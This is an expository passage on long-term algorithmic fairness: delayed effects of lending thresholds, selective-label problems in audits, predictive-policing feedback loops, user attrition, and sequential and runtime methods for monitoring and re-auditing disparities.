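Companies often choose between models by weighing accuracy or profit against fairness on past data. In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) report that some of these trade-offs disappear once a model changes the population it is applied to. They consider a lender that sets its cut-offs using a fairness weight between 0 and 1. On past data, a higher weight never increases profit. They then let each policy change people's scores and evaluate it on the population that results, D(θ).

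A lender loses almost nothing, on average, by approving an applicant just below its break-even point. If the applicant repays, their score rises and they become a profitable customer next time, and if they default, the lender can refuse them. A slightly more generous lender can therefore earn more and be fairer in the second round.

Valdrighi and colleagues tested this on the same kind of credit-score data, with 500,000 simulated applicants. A default lowered an applicant's credit score by 150 points, and a refusal lowered it by 50. They measured fairness by the rejection rate of the worse-off group, so the lender could become fairer only by approving more of that group. When a repaid loan added 75 points, for every fairness weight below about 0.19 there was a higher weight that was better for the lender or the worse-off group and worse for neither. At a weight of 0.19, the cut-off for Black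 applicants was about 580 instead of 655, and the cut-off for white applicants hadn't changed.

The result was different when they measured fairness by the gap in rejection rates, as demographic parity does. The lender could then close the gap partly by refusing more white applicants, whose cut-off rose from about 600 to 700. White applicants were 88 per cent of the population, so this cost the lender more than it gained from approving Black applicants. The lender did best in the second round when it gave fairness no weight.

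Valdrighi and colleagues also found that accuracy and fairness can both improve while borrowers become worse off. They simulated an extreme case in which scores could only fall, and only after a default. The fairer policies approved more Black applicants, many of whom defaulted and lost points. The lender's accuracy improved in the second round because it correctly refused more people. An auditor who saw smaller errors and a smaller gap in approvals would probably have judged this an improvement.

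### How responses alter the conflict between criteria

Proofs by Chouldechova and by Kleinberg and colleagues show that equalized odds and predictive parity conflict when groups have different base rates. But base rates can depend on the algorithm. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, study people who decide whether to meet a requirement, such as filing an honest tax return, knowing that an algorithm will judge them. If their responses make the base rates equal, both criteria can hold.

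In the model, meeting the requirement costs a person c, and a favourable decision is worth r. Someone who meets the requirement gets a favourable decision with probability TPR, and someone who doesn't gets one with probability FPR. It is therefore worth meeting the requirement if

c ≤ r × (TPR − FPR)

A group's base rate is the share of its members for whom this holds. The institution can raise the base rate by making favourable decisions more valuable.

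Suppose our lender's applicants can become good risks by first paying off old debts, and the cost of paying them off follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of 0 in group A and 1 in group B, where people earn less. With error rates of 80 and 20 per cent, the right-hand side is 0.6r. If r, the value of a loan, is 1 for everybody, 73 per cent of A and 34 per cent of B will pay off their debts. To bring B up to 73 per cent, the lender would have to make a loan worth 2.67 to B's members, for example by charging them less interest. Both groups would then have the same base rate, error rates and predictive value, and even the same selection rate.

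The drawback is that the same decision has different consequences for the two groups. Penn and Patty proved that this is unavoidable if costs are higher throughout one group's distribution, as they are here. If the two distributions cross, the same stakes can sometimes work for both groups. Penn and Patty don't recommend unequal stakes, and a US lender that set interest rates by race could expect a claim of disparate treatment. They credit Somerstep, Ritov and Sun with a related result from 2024, in which an institution avoids the conflict by gradually steering the population until the groups respond alike.

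None of this overturns the original proofs, which apply to any one population at any one time. It also doesn't help with past behaviour, such as a criminal record, which people can no longer change.

### How much depends on the assumptions

Static criteria can improve long-run outcomes. Liu and colleagues cite a 2018 model of the labour market by Lily Hu and Yiling Chen, in which employers must hire equally from both groups for temporary jobs. This eventually leads to equal outcomes in permanent jobs, where the rule doesn't apply. The lending models also contain regions where demographic parity raises the disadvantaged group's scores. They disagree about how large those regions are, partly because they assume different things about what happens to people:

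| Model | After repayment | After default | After refusal | Pool of applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Score rises by 75 | Score falls by 150 | No change | Fixed |
| Palit and colleagues | Wealth rises | No change | No change | Depends on wealth and past approvals |
| Valdrighi and colleagues, main experiment | Score rises by 75 | Score falls by 150 | Score falls by 50 | Fixed |

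Even the choice of baseline can change the conclusion. In the Google simulations, the disadvantaged group did better under profit maximisation than under equal opportunity, while in Eutopia, women ended up far behind under both.

Our lender's result is just as sensitive. The table shows the change in B's mean score if a repaid loan still adds 75 points but a default subtracts fewer than 150.

| Points lost after a default | Original rule | Demographic parity |
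|---|---|---|
| 150 | +6.0 | −1.2 |
| 100 | +12.0 | +8.4 |
| 50 | +18.0 | +18.0 |
| 25 | +21.0 | +22.8 |

Demographic parity lowers B's mean score only when a default takes many points off a borrower's score, and it is the better rule for B if a default takes off less than 50 points. It would also be the better rule at 150 points if each refusal harmed the applicant more than a 60-point drop would. Liu and colleagues assume that a refusal does no harm, since a declined application has only a small effect on a credit score. That is reasonable for the score itself, but someone who can't get a loan to repair a car may lose a job. The models also leave out the wider economy, which Liu and colleagues think could matter more than a bank's selection rule over long periods.

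An auditor would need measurements to choose between these assumptions. The lender could learn how repayment and default affect borrowers by checking their scores a few years later, but it has no similar record of the people it refused.

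## How decisions select the data that later audits use

Ordinary audits also lack records on refused applicants, so they can't check whether those people would have repaid. A system that decides whom to lend to, or where to send police, also determines which outcomes get recorded. It can therefore distort the evidence about its own fairness even if it changes nobody's circumstances.

### What the lender's records leave out

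Researchers use the term "selective labels" for outcomes that an organisation sees only after a certain decision, such as repayment after a loan approval. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that courts likewise see whether defendants miss hearings only if they release them, because a defendant held in jail can't miss one.

Without the assumption that we know who would repay, the hypothetical lender's records would contain only this:

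| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved and repaid | 480 | 320 |
| Approved and defaulted | 80 | 120 |
| Refused, outcome unknown | 440 | 560 |

The lender can calculate two of the usual rates exactly. It can calculate only a range for the others, by assuming first that none of the refused applicants would have repaid and then that all of them would have.

| Rate | Known from the records? | Group A | Group B |
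|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | Yes | 56% | 44% |
| Positive predictive value | Yes | 85.7% | 72.7% |
| Base rate | No | 48% to 92% | 32% to 88% |
| True positive rate | No | 52% to 100% | 36% to 100% |
| False positive rate | No | 15% to 100% | 18% to 100% |

The lender approves 80 per cent of good borrowers in both groups, so it satisfies equal opportunity. But if 200 of the people it refused in B would have repaid, instead of 80, B's true positive rate would be 61.5 per cent and the lender would fail, even though its records would be the same.

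If an auditor uses only approved loans, the true positive rates are 480 / 480 and 320 / 320, or 100 per cent in both groups, because the lender approved everyone in the data. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* that the gap between groups measured this way is always zero. A lender that refused nine out of ten good borrowers in B and none in A would get the same result.

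Assuming that refused applicants would have repaid as often as approved ones doesn't help either. Each group's true positive rate then equals its selection rate, 56 per cent in A and 44 per cent in B, so comparing the true positive rates measures only demographic parity.

### Testing a new model on old loans

The problem is harder to spot when an auditor tests a new model on loans that an earlier system approved. The new model would refuse some of those borrowers, so the auditor gets a true positive rate below 100 per cent, which looks like a real measurement but covers only people the earlier system approved.

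Suppose the lender's old loan officers approved 480 of the 600 good borrowers in A but only 200 of the 400 in B. A new model approves 90 per cent of the good borrowers the officers approved and 40 per cent of those they refused.

| Good borrowers the new model approves | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Among those the officers approved | 432 of 480 (90%) | 180 of 200 (90%) |
| Among those the officers refused | 48 of 120 (40%) | 80 of 200 (40%) |
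| Among all good borrowers | 480 of 600 (80%) | 260 of 400 (65%) |

The model satisfies equal opportunity perfectly on the old loans, but violates it by 15 percentage points among all applicants, disadvantaging the group that the officers treated more harshly.

Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, call the cause "disparate benefit of the doubt". The officers approved borderline applicants in A more often than those in B, so the B applicants who got loans are unusually safe borrowers, and their records make the model look better for B than it is. Kallus and Zhou prove that, under certain conditions, a model adjusted to be fair on such data stays unfair to the same group. In their simulation of 100,000 loan applicants, the adjustment always set the disadvantaged group's cut-off too high.

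### Correcting for the missing outcomes

One correction gives extra weight to approved people who resemble those refused. Suppose 400 applicants in B have similar middling scores. The lender approved 100 of them, and 60 repaid. If each approved applicant represents four applicants, about 240 of the 400 would have repaid.

This works only if the 100 were like the other 300. If a loan officer picked the 100 after an interview and kept no notes, the true figure is probably lower. The lender must also have approved some people of every kind. A lender that refuses everyone below a fixed score has no approved applicants below that score to reweight, which is one reason to approve a few applicants at random.

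Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, show how to do such weighting with margins of error. They also show that an auditor can sometimes establish, without any assumption about the people refused, that another rule would be more accurate for both groups and no less fair. This holds when accuracy means the share of correct decisions and fairness means equal selection rates. The result could matter in disparate-impact cases, which can turn on whether a less discriminatory alternative was available. They have not yet applied the method to a real system.

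An auditor can also train a model to predict the missing outcomes. Valdrighi and colleagues show that the resulting error depends on both how wrong the predictions are and how often the system refuses each group. For instance, if the model overestimated the share of refused applicants who would repay by 10 percentage points in both groups, the lender's estimated true positive rate would fall from 80 to 74.5 per cent in A and to 70.2 per cent in B. The auditor would report a gap of 4.4 points where none exists, only because the lender refuses more people in B.

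Valdrighi and colleagues built these ideas into a decision-making algorithm called SELLF. It predicts the missing outcomes, weights the data, and approves more uncertain applicants to improve its predictions. They tested it in a simulated credit market where scores also changed after each loan.

| Lending algorithm | Average gap in true positive rates | Lender's resources (started at 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
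| Profit only | 38 points | 1,625 |
| Fairness goal, measured on approved applicants | 37 points | 1,627 |
| Same fairness goal, all outcomes known | 5 points | 1,157 |
| SELLF | 3 points | 1,246 |

The algorithm that measured fairness on approved applicants behaved almost as if it had no fairness goal, as the proof predicts. SELLF nearly closed the gap, but the lender gained only about 40 per cent as much as when it pursued profit alone. In a simulated school-admission programme, no algorithm reached the target of 5 points. All these results come from simulations that drew their starting populations from real data but used invented rules for how people change. SELLF learned by trial over the course of 500,000 simulated decisions, and Valdrighi and colleagues acknowledge that this may be unacceptable where the stakes are high.

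### Predicting drug crime in Oakland

A lender's missing outcomes stay missing, but a police force keeps adding to its records, and it adds more where its officers already are. Software that uses those records to decide where officers go next can create a feedback loop.

Kristian Lum and William Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, tested this with the published algorithm of PredPol, a company that sold crime forecasts to police. They estimated drug use across Oakland, California, from a national health survey and a synthetic population that matched the city's, so that they could compare police records with data the police hadn't produced. Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city, but drug arrests in 2010 were about 200 times as common in two clusters of largely non-white, low-income neighbourhoods as elsewhere.

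Lum and Isaac then ran the algorithm for every day of 2011. It would have targeted Black people at about twice the rate of white people, although the two groups' estimated drug use was roughly equal. These hypothetical patrols didn't affect the records, so the disparity came from bias already in the data rather than from feedback.

"To predict and serve?" simulated a feedback loop by adding 20 per cent to the recorded crime wherever the algorithm sent patrols, then feeding the new records into the next day's forecast. The forecasts increasingly concentrated crime in the places the algorithm already targeted. Because the 20 per cent was an assumption, the simulation shows how a loop could work, but not how strong it would be in Oakland.

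The Markup (2021) points out that the study also didn't use any forecasts that PredPol had given to a police force. Critics objected that PredPol doesn't forecast drug crime. In *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the human-rights research group HRDAG, Lum replied that drug crime was the offence with an independent survey to compare against, and that the loop would distort even records that started out representative. This defends the argument about loops well, but it doesn't show that burglary forecasts would have the same racial gap.

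Lum and Isaac write that predictive policing software "is predicting future policing, not future crime". An auditor who compared its forecasts with later police records could easily conclude that the forecasts were accurate, because officers had gone where the software sent them and recorded crime there.

### The urn model

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, explain the loop mathematically. In their model, one officer covers two areas, North and South, and an urn holds a red ball for every recorded incident in North and a black ball for every one in South. Each day the officer draws a ball, patrols the matching area and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, they add another ball of that colour.

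Suppose the two areas have the same amount of crime and the officer finds an incident on every patrol. The first days might go like this:

| Day | North's records | South's records | Chance of patrolling North | Area patrolled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 50% | North |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 60% | North |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 67% | South |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 57% | North |
| 5 | 5 | 3 | 63% | North |

The split eventually settles at a level that depends on luck and the starting records, not on crime. If each area starts with two records, there is a 43 per cent chance that one area's share of patrols will settle above 70 per cent. If the police start with 60 records from North and 40 from South, the split will probably stay near 60 to 40, so any bias in those records persists.

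If the true crime rates in two areas differ at all, the area with more crime eventually gets every patrol. Ensign and colleagues give the example of a 10 per cent chance of finding crime in one area and 11 per cent in the other. Patrols in proportion to crime would send the officer to the second area 52 per cent of the time, but under the model the officer eventually goes there every time. The second area's crime records grow at a higher percentage rate, so they come to make up nearly all of the total.

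This can take a very long time, though. With those rates and 100 records each to start, the second area would on average have only about 59 per cent of the records once the total reached 10,000. The loop runs faster when old records expire. In simulations with Oakland figures, Ensign and colleagues gave each record a 1 per cent chance of disappearing each day. Over 1,000 days the patrols converged on the busier of two areas, although it had only 56.7 per cent of their combined crime.

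Residents' crime reports weaken the loop because they don't depend on patrols. If these reports count as much as crimes officers discover, the model's formula gives the busier Oakland area about 60 per cent of patrols instead of all of them. That is close to the right answer, but it assumes that residents of both areas report crime equally often. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing Systems* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of Bogotá in which districts where victims reported less got fewer predicted hot spots, regardless of how much crime they had.

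Ensign and colleagues propose correcting the records before the software uses them. Suppose the officer spends 90 of 100 days in North and 10 in South, and finds a crime on one day in ten in both. The records show nine crimes in North and one in South. The police then discard each North record with a probability of 90 per cent and each South record with a probability of 10 per cent. This leaves an average of 0.9 records from each area, correctly reflecting their equal crime rates. The police could instead divide each area's count by its share of patrols, which keeps all the data and gives 10 for both areas (9 / 0.9 and 1 / 0.1). Crimes reported by residents don't need this correction.

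With this change, the simulated urns moved towards the true crime rates. PredPol's forecasts did too, on average, though they stayed noisy. The correction assumes that an officer is equally likely to notice a given crime in either area. If officers search people more aggressively in North, the corrected records will still overstate crime there. An auditor could use the same method only if the police recorded where they patrolled.

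### Evidence from real cities

Replacing the software with a simpler method may not remove the loop. Semsar and colleagues used Baltimore's 2019 crime records to simulate 300 days of policing under PredPol's algorithm and under ordinary hot-spot policing, which sends officers where recorded crime is densest. Both produced feedback. PredPol was usually fairer and more accurate on average, and in some settings the bias led to more police in White neighbourhoods. Semsar and colleagues conclude that PredPol's bias grew faster, which could make it worse in the long run. Their results are mixed, since the racial gap in police numbers changed fastest under a hot-spot method in five of the eight settings.

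Field evidence is much thinner. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) analysed a randomised trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between 2011 and 2013. Each day, officers got a map of 20 small target areas picked by either an algorithm or a human analyst, assigned at random. The racial make-up of the people arrested didn't differ significantly between algorithm days and analyst days. The algorithm's target areas had roughly twice as many arrests as the analyst's, but also roughly twice as much crime, so arrests per crime were about the same or lower.

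This is good evidence that the algorithm didn't immediately make arrests more racially skewed than the analysts' maps did. It is weak evidence about feedback loops, because the algorithm used data on burglaries and car crimes, which victims mostly report themselves, and switching maps from day to day can't reveal a bias that builds up over years. Two of the three authors had also helped develop the algorithm.

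In *Algorithmic Policing*, Jabri (2023) studied a large US jurisdiction that used PredPol. In November 2019 the police changed which crimes the forecasts covered. PredPol kept calculating the old target areas but did not send them to officers, which gave Jabri a comparison. Targeting reduced serious property and violent crime by about 3 incidents per 1,000 areas per shift, or nearly 30 per cent. Recorded traffic incidents seemed to rise, though this result was only marginally significant. Racial disparities in arrests for serious violent crime also widened, mainly because arrests of white people fell.

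Patrols therefore change the records, but the type of crime determines whether the recorded count rises or falls. If officers deter burglary, fewer burglaries enter the data and the area becomes less likely to be a target next time. An auditor might count a correct forecast as a false alarm because the patrol prevented the crime. Patrols increase recorded traffic offences, since officers mostly have to be there to record them. However, the forecasts Jabri studied didn't use traffic offences, and the jurisdiction kept no data on where patrols actually went. Neither field study traced how patrols changed the records and how those records then changed later forecasts.

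### When badly served users leave

People can also remove themselves from the data. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, model a service, such as speech recognition, whose users are more likely to quit if it works badly for them. In each round, the number of users in a group becomes

users next round = users now × share who stay + new users

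In the simplest version, the share of users who stay is one minus the error rate, so the service loses one user for each mistake. A group's size then levels off at its number of new users per round divided by its error rate. Suppose 100 native and 100 non-native speakers join a speech-recognition service every round, and the software never changes.

| | Native speakers | Non-native speakers | Average error |
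|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1,000 users, 5% error | 1,000 users, 30% error | 17.5% |
| After levelling off | 2,000 users, 5% error | 333 users, 30% error | 8.6% |

The average error halves even though the software works no better for anyone. *Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems* (2019) notes that overall accuracy can rise this way even while accuracy for the shrinking group falls. If the company retrained its software on the remaining users and the error for non-native speakers rose to 40 per cent, the average would level off at 8.9 per cent, still about half the original figure.

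An auditor who compared the two groups would notice the gap between 5 and 30 per cent, but departures can also hide a problem within a group. Suppose that, among the non-native speakers who join, the software misunderstands half of them 10 per cent of the time and the other half 50 per cent of the time. By the same formula, 500 people from the first half and 100 from the second remain, and the group's measured error drops from 30 to 17 per cent. As a group shrinks, its margins of error also widen, and if it falls below 2 per cent of the data, New York's rules for hiring tools would let an auditor exclude the group.

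Disparities can develop even between groups that start out equal. Hashimoto and colleagues simulated two groups of the same size that a model initially served equally well. Chance made one group slightly smaller, retraining then favoured the larger one, and after 500 rounds the smaller group had almost disappeared. They propose training the model to limit its error for the worst-served users, as long as those users make up at least a chosen share of the total. This method needs no data on group membership and kept both groups in the simulation. Hashimoto and colleagues consider it unsuitable for loans, criminal justice or admissions, because the worst-served users may not match a protected group.

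Hashimoto and colleagues also tried the method on software that suggests the next word as people type. Paid volunteers used it to copy tweets in African-American or Standard American English, then rated it and answered whether they would keep using it. With the new training method, the share of people typing African-American English who would keep using the software rose from 70 to 85 per cent. The answers came from real people, but the researchers simulated the departures because a live experiment would have cost too much. The study therefore did not measure how many badly served users leave a real service, or how quickly.

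## How disparities can be monitored while a system runs

A company that wants to notice changes in disparities before its next yearly audit can recalculate its fairness figures every month, or after every decision. But ordinary statistical tests assume that an auditor collects one sample and looks at it once. Continuous monitoring needs different methods, many of which require assumptions about how the system and its applicants change.

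### Why repeating an ordinary test misleads

Suppose a lender approves two groups at the same rate, and an auditor tests for a difference every month at the 5 per cent level. Each test has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. If the months are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46 per cent. Over five years it is 95 per cent.

The auditor can correct for this by requiring stronger evidence in each test. A significance level of 0.42 per cent (5 / 12) keeps the risk of a false alarm over the whole year below 5 per cent, but only if the auditor stops after twelve tests. To continue indefinitely, the auditor could start at 2.5 per cent and halve the level each month, which keeps the sum of the levels below 5 per cent. By the twelfth month, the level is 0.0012 per cent. A gap would then have to be about 4.4 standard errors to trigger an alarm, compared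 with about 2 in an ordinary test, so the auditor would probably miss a modest disparity that began late in the year.

### Sequential testing by betting

Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, propose a test that an auditor can check as often as they like. The auditor starts with an imaginary $1 and bets that the model favours one group. Each pair of applicants, one from group A and one from group B, multiplies the auditor's wealth by

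1 + λ(a − b)

Here a is 1 if the lender approves the applicant from A and 0 if it refuses, and b is the same for the applicant from B. The stake, λ, is a number the auditor must choose before seeing the two decisions. With a stake of 0.2, a short run might go like this:

| Pair | Applicant from A | Applicant from B | Wealth multiplied by | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Approved | Refused | 1.2 | $1.20 |
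| 2 | Approved | Approved | 1 | $1.20 |
| 3 | Refused | Approved | 0.8 | $0.96 |
| 4 | Approved | Refused | 1.2 | $1.15 |
| 5 | Approved | Refused | 1.2 | $1.38 |

The alarm sounds when wealth reaches 1/α, where α is the highest acceptable chance of a false alarm. If α is 5 per cent, the threshold is $20.

If the lender treats the groups equally, this is a fair game, and no choice of stakes or stopping date can raise the auditor's expected wealth above the original $1. If the auditor plans to quit on reaching $20, their expected wealth is at least $20 times the chance of getting there, because wealth can't fall below zero. The chance of ever reaching $20 is therefore at most 5 per cent, however often the auditor looks and whenever they stop. This result is called Ville's inequality.

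The hypothetical lender approves 56 per cent of group A and 44 per cent of group B. With a stake of 0.2, the auditor's wealth would reach $20 after a little over 200 pairs on average. An ordinary test would need about 270 applicants from each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the same gap. The comparison favours betting, because the auditor wouldn't know in advance that 0.2 is close to the ideal stake for a gap of this size. A stake of 0.5 would usually lose money on this lender even though the gap is real. Chugg and colleagues' method therefore starts with a stake of zero and adjusts it after each pair, using only earlier results.

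The basic test checks for any gap, however small. To tolerate a gap of up to ε, the auditor subtracts ε from each difference and splits the money between two bets, one in each direction. Chugg and colleagues show that the time to detection then grows roughly with 1/(Δ − ε)², where Δ is the true gap. If A's approval rate is 56 per cent, the four-fifths rule allows a gap of 11.2 percentage points. The lender's gap is 12 points, and detecting the 0.8-point excess would take at least 225 times as many applicants as detecting that a gap exists.

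The same test works if the model or the applicants change while the system runs. It will eventually detect a gap that opens and stays open, but it may miss one that closes again.

Chugg and colleagues compared betting with repeated ordinary tests on records of credit defaults, US census responses and health insurance. They trained simple models that violated equal opportunity, by about 3 percentage points in the credit data and 6 in the insurance data. Repeating an uncorrected test after each batch of records produced far too many false alarms. Halving the significance level with each test controlled the false alarms but delayed detection. Betting kept false alarms below the chosen level and was almost always the fastest method at a given false-alarm rate. In another experiment, they replaced a fair model with an unfair one after 400 steps, and betting again outperformed the corrected test.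 These experiments replayed existing datasets with every outcome known, so they tested the statistical methods but not the difficulty of getting records from a company.

### Adding up small changes

Amazon's SageMaker Clarify recalculates bias figures for each scheduled period and sends an alert if that period's confidence interval falls outside an allowed range, according to *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026). Judging each period separately can miss a small but lasting change, which may never look unusual in any single period. The paper instead uses a cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which carries small excesses over from one period to the next.

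Suppose 1,000 people from each group apply to the lender every month, and the gap in approval rates is normally 12 points. Each month, the monitor subtracts 14 from the gap and adds the result to a running total, which never goes below zero. It raises an alarm when the total passes 5. If the next four gaps are 16, 15, 16 and 15 points, the total goes to 2, 3, 5 and then 6. The alarm sounds in the fourth month, although no single month's gap differs enough from 12 to fail an ordinary test.

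The threshold determines how often the monitor raises false alarms and how long it takes to detect a real change. By a standard approximation, a monitor with a threshold of 5 raises a false alarm about once in 23 years and takes about four months to detect a lasting rise to 15.5 points. Lowering the threshold to 3 cuts the delay to under three months but causes a false alarm about every four or five years. A CUSUM monitor will raise a false alarm if it runs for long enough, whereas the betting test limits the chance of ever raising one.

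*KAISEN* (2026) applies CUSUM to gaps in error rates between groups of patients and reports both quantities. It describes the work as a first attempt, far from a validated tool for hospitals, and notes that little research has used such methods to monitor fairness in medicine.

### Runtime monitors and what they assume

A sequential test determines when to raise an alarm. A runtime monitor is a program that estimates the size of the disparity, with a margin of error, after each new decision. The tool *FairMon* (2026), for example, plots fairness measures as decisions arrive, so a user can see when a measure crosses a limit.

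Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, set out what such a monitor can know. They treat each decision as the toss of a coin whose chance of heads may change over time. For a lender, heads is an approval, and each group has its own coin. A monitor might estimate three things about a group:

- the share of its applicants the lender has approved so far
- the average chance of approval those applicants had
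- the chance of approval now

A group's observed rate of favorable outcomes can be counted from the system's decisions. It can differ from the group's underlying rate, because a group can have a lucky month, and from its current rate, because an average over three years is a poor guide to today's rate. Comparing the two groups' figures gives the disparity.

How much a monitor can estimate depends on what it may assume about how these chances change:

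| Assumption | What the monitor can estimate |
|---|---|
| None | The approval rate so far, but not the rate in the long run |
| The chance of approval never changes | Past, current and future rates |
| The system switches between a few states in a regular pattern, and the monitor sees which state it is in | Current rates and rates over a fixed number of future decisions |
| The same, but the monitor can't see the state | The long-run rate, if it knows a limit on how slowly the system settles into its pattern |
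| Each event changes the chance by a known amount | The current rate and the average chance so far |

Even a long record of decisions can't predict a lender's long-run approval rate without assumptions about its future policy, because the lender could reverse that policy tomorrow. If an assumption is wrong, the monitor can report a wrong rate with a small margin of error. Suppose a lender alternates between long strict periods, when it approves 10 per cent of applicants, and equally long generous periods, when it approves 90 per cent. A monitor that assumes a constant rate and starts in a strict period will report about 10 per cent with a shrinking margin of error, although the long-run rate is 50 per cent.

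The guarantee can also take two forms. A "pointwise" monitor has, say, a 95 per cent chance of being right on any given date, but if it runs forever it will almost certainly be wrong at some point. A "uniform" monitor has a 95 per cent chance of being right on every date at once, which suits someone who watches continuously and acts on the first bad reading. After 1,000 applicants with a constant chance of approval, Cano and colleagues' formulas give a margin of 4.3 percentage points for the pointwise monitor and 9.4 for the uniform one. The uniform monitor would need about 5,000 applicants to match the pointwise margin.

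Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties*, built a monitor that comes closer to measuring delayed impact. It tracks the gap between two groups' average credit scores while a bank lends to them. An outside watchdog could run it without knowing the bank's model or who is likely to repay, but would need each applicant's score and group, the bank's decision, whether the borrower repaid, and how much each event changes the group's average. If repayment adds 75 points to a borrower's score and default removes 150, one repayment raises the average of a group of 1,000 by 0.075 points and one default lowers it by 0.15.

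In simulated lending, the monitor tracked the gap closely and needed very little computing power. The simulation supplied the size of each change, but a real bank would have to measure it. The lending models described earlier differ on these changes, including whether a refusal harms the applicant. If the assumed change is wrong, the estimate can drift from the true value. The monitor also treats repayment as if it happened immediately after the loan.

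### Updates that preserve an audit's verdict

A monitor detects a change after it has happened. An auditor could also work out in advance which updates a company can make to its model without changing the audit's result. This would help because a full audit can take several months, and the company may want to improve the model in that time.

In *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, Ajarra and Basu study how to audit a model that a company may later change. The company tells the auditor what kinds of model it might switch to. The auditor uses a sample of the current model's decisions to estimate the gap in selection rates between groups, then looks for possible replacements with nearly the same gap. The company can therefore change many individual decisions as long as the gap stays about the same.

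For a finite list of candidate models, the sample needed grows with 1/ε², where ε is the error the auditor will accept, so halving the error takes four times as many decisions. The sample grows much more slowly with the length of the list. By Ajarra and Basu's formula for finding one suitable model, at 95 per cent confidence, going from a thousand candidates to a million takes only about 60 per cent more data. For infinite families of models, they define a measure of complexity that counts only the ways a family can treat the two groups differently. They prove that an audit is possible if this measure is finite, and that the measure is never larger than the standard measure of how hard the family is to learn. No sample is large enough for a family of unlimited complexity, but this is mostly a theoretical problem, since real models have a limited number of parameters.

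In the experiments, the company replaced a simple statistical model with a neural network or a random forest, which combines many decision trees. With 1,000 labelled records, the error in the estimated gap was 2.3 percentage points on the COMPAS data and 0.8 points on data about students' grades. The 2.3-point error could matter for a company close to a legal threshold.

The approval also applies only to the population the auditor sampled. Two models with the same gap this year could have different gaps next year because they may respond differently to the base-rate shifts that Asiaee and Aryan studied.

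### How reliable before-and-after comparisons are

After updating a model, a company may want to claim that the update reduced a disparity. In *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, Ceross and Zhu test how far an auditor can trust such claims. In their design, the auditor runs both the updated model and the original on the same people in each of ten periods. The auditor calculates the size of the gap between groups for each model, ignoring which group is ahead, and averages the difference between the two models' gaps over the periods. Because both models are run on the same people, a change in the applicants can't be mistaken for an effect of the update.

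Ceross and Zhu simulated 20 histories of a model and its updates, and audited each one 100 times with 1,250 people per period. They knew the true change in each history, so they could count wrong conclusions. They drew a conclusion from an audit only if its 95 per cent interval lay entirely outside or entirely within a margin of half a percentage point. They built the intervals with two common methods, "percentile" and "basic". Both resample the audit's data thousands of times to see how much the estimate varies, and here their intervals had the same width but slightly different positions.

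| Result for gaps in true positive rates | Percentile method | Basic method |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals that contained the true change | 92.2% | 84.55% |
| Correct conclusions, out of 2,000 audits | 78 | 376 |
| Wrong conclusions | 3 | 43 |
| No conclusion | 1,919 | 1,581 |
| Wrong conclusions as a share of all conclusions | 3.7% | 10.3% |

The basic method reached about five times as many conclusions as the safer method, so an auditor who wanted clear answers would prefer it. But a larger share of its conclusions were wrong, and 13 of the 43 wrong conclusions reported a reduction that hadn't happened. The safer method reached no conclusion 96 per cent of the time, even with 12,500 people per audit.

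Chance tends to make small gaps look bigger. Even when two groups have equal rates, a sample will almost always show some difference, and that difference counts as a gap whichever group is ahead. Ceross and Zhu give an example in which the original model has no gap and the updated one has a gap of 5 points. With 500 people in one group and 2,000 in the other, the original's estimated gap averages 2 points and the updated model's averages 5.04, so the update appears to add about 3 points instead of 5. Averaging more periods reduces the random variation but not this error, so the auditor becomes more confident in a wrong estimate.

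Even a real reduction in a disparity may not help anyone. In Ceross and Zhu's illustration with US census data, updating a model that predicts employment narrowed the average gap in false positive rates between Black and white people by 0.69 points, while the rate for Black people rose by 0.56 points. When they weighted the same records by the number of people each represents, the gap widened by 0.53 points. They recommend that auditors fix the margin before seeing the results, report each group's rates separately and accept that some audits will be inconclusive. Unless auditors do this, a company's claim to have reduced bias is hard to assess.

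### When to audit again

A fixed date, a change in the model or an alarm from a monitor could each trigger a new audit.

| Trigger | What it catches | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed interval | Any change still present on the audit date | Changes that come and go between audits |
| Model change | Retraining and replacement that the deployer knows about | Changes in the applicants and unannounced changes by the provider |
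| Alarm | Lasting changes in the monitored figure, whatever the cause | Changes in figures nobody monitors, and small changes in small groups |

Audits at fixed intervals are the easiest to enforce, since a regulator only has to check a date, but they can use methods better suited to systems that rarely change. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to hire independent auditors every year. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) examined the first reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. The reports covered advertising, recommendations and the protection of minors, but not fairness between groups. The auditors used techniques from financial auditing, such as inspecting records and interviewing managers. These techniques can show that a control worked on the day of the audit, but a recommendation system may behave differently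 the next week.

A trigger based on model changes would have missed the narrowing gap in Barcelona because nobody recorded an update there. Such a trigger also works only if the deployer knows about updates, and Facchini's records didn't identify which model had answered when the model's name stayed the same.

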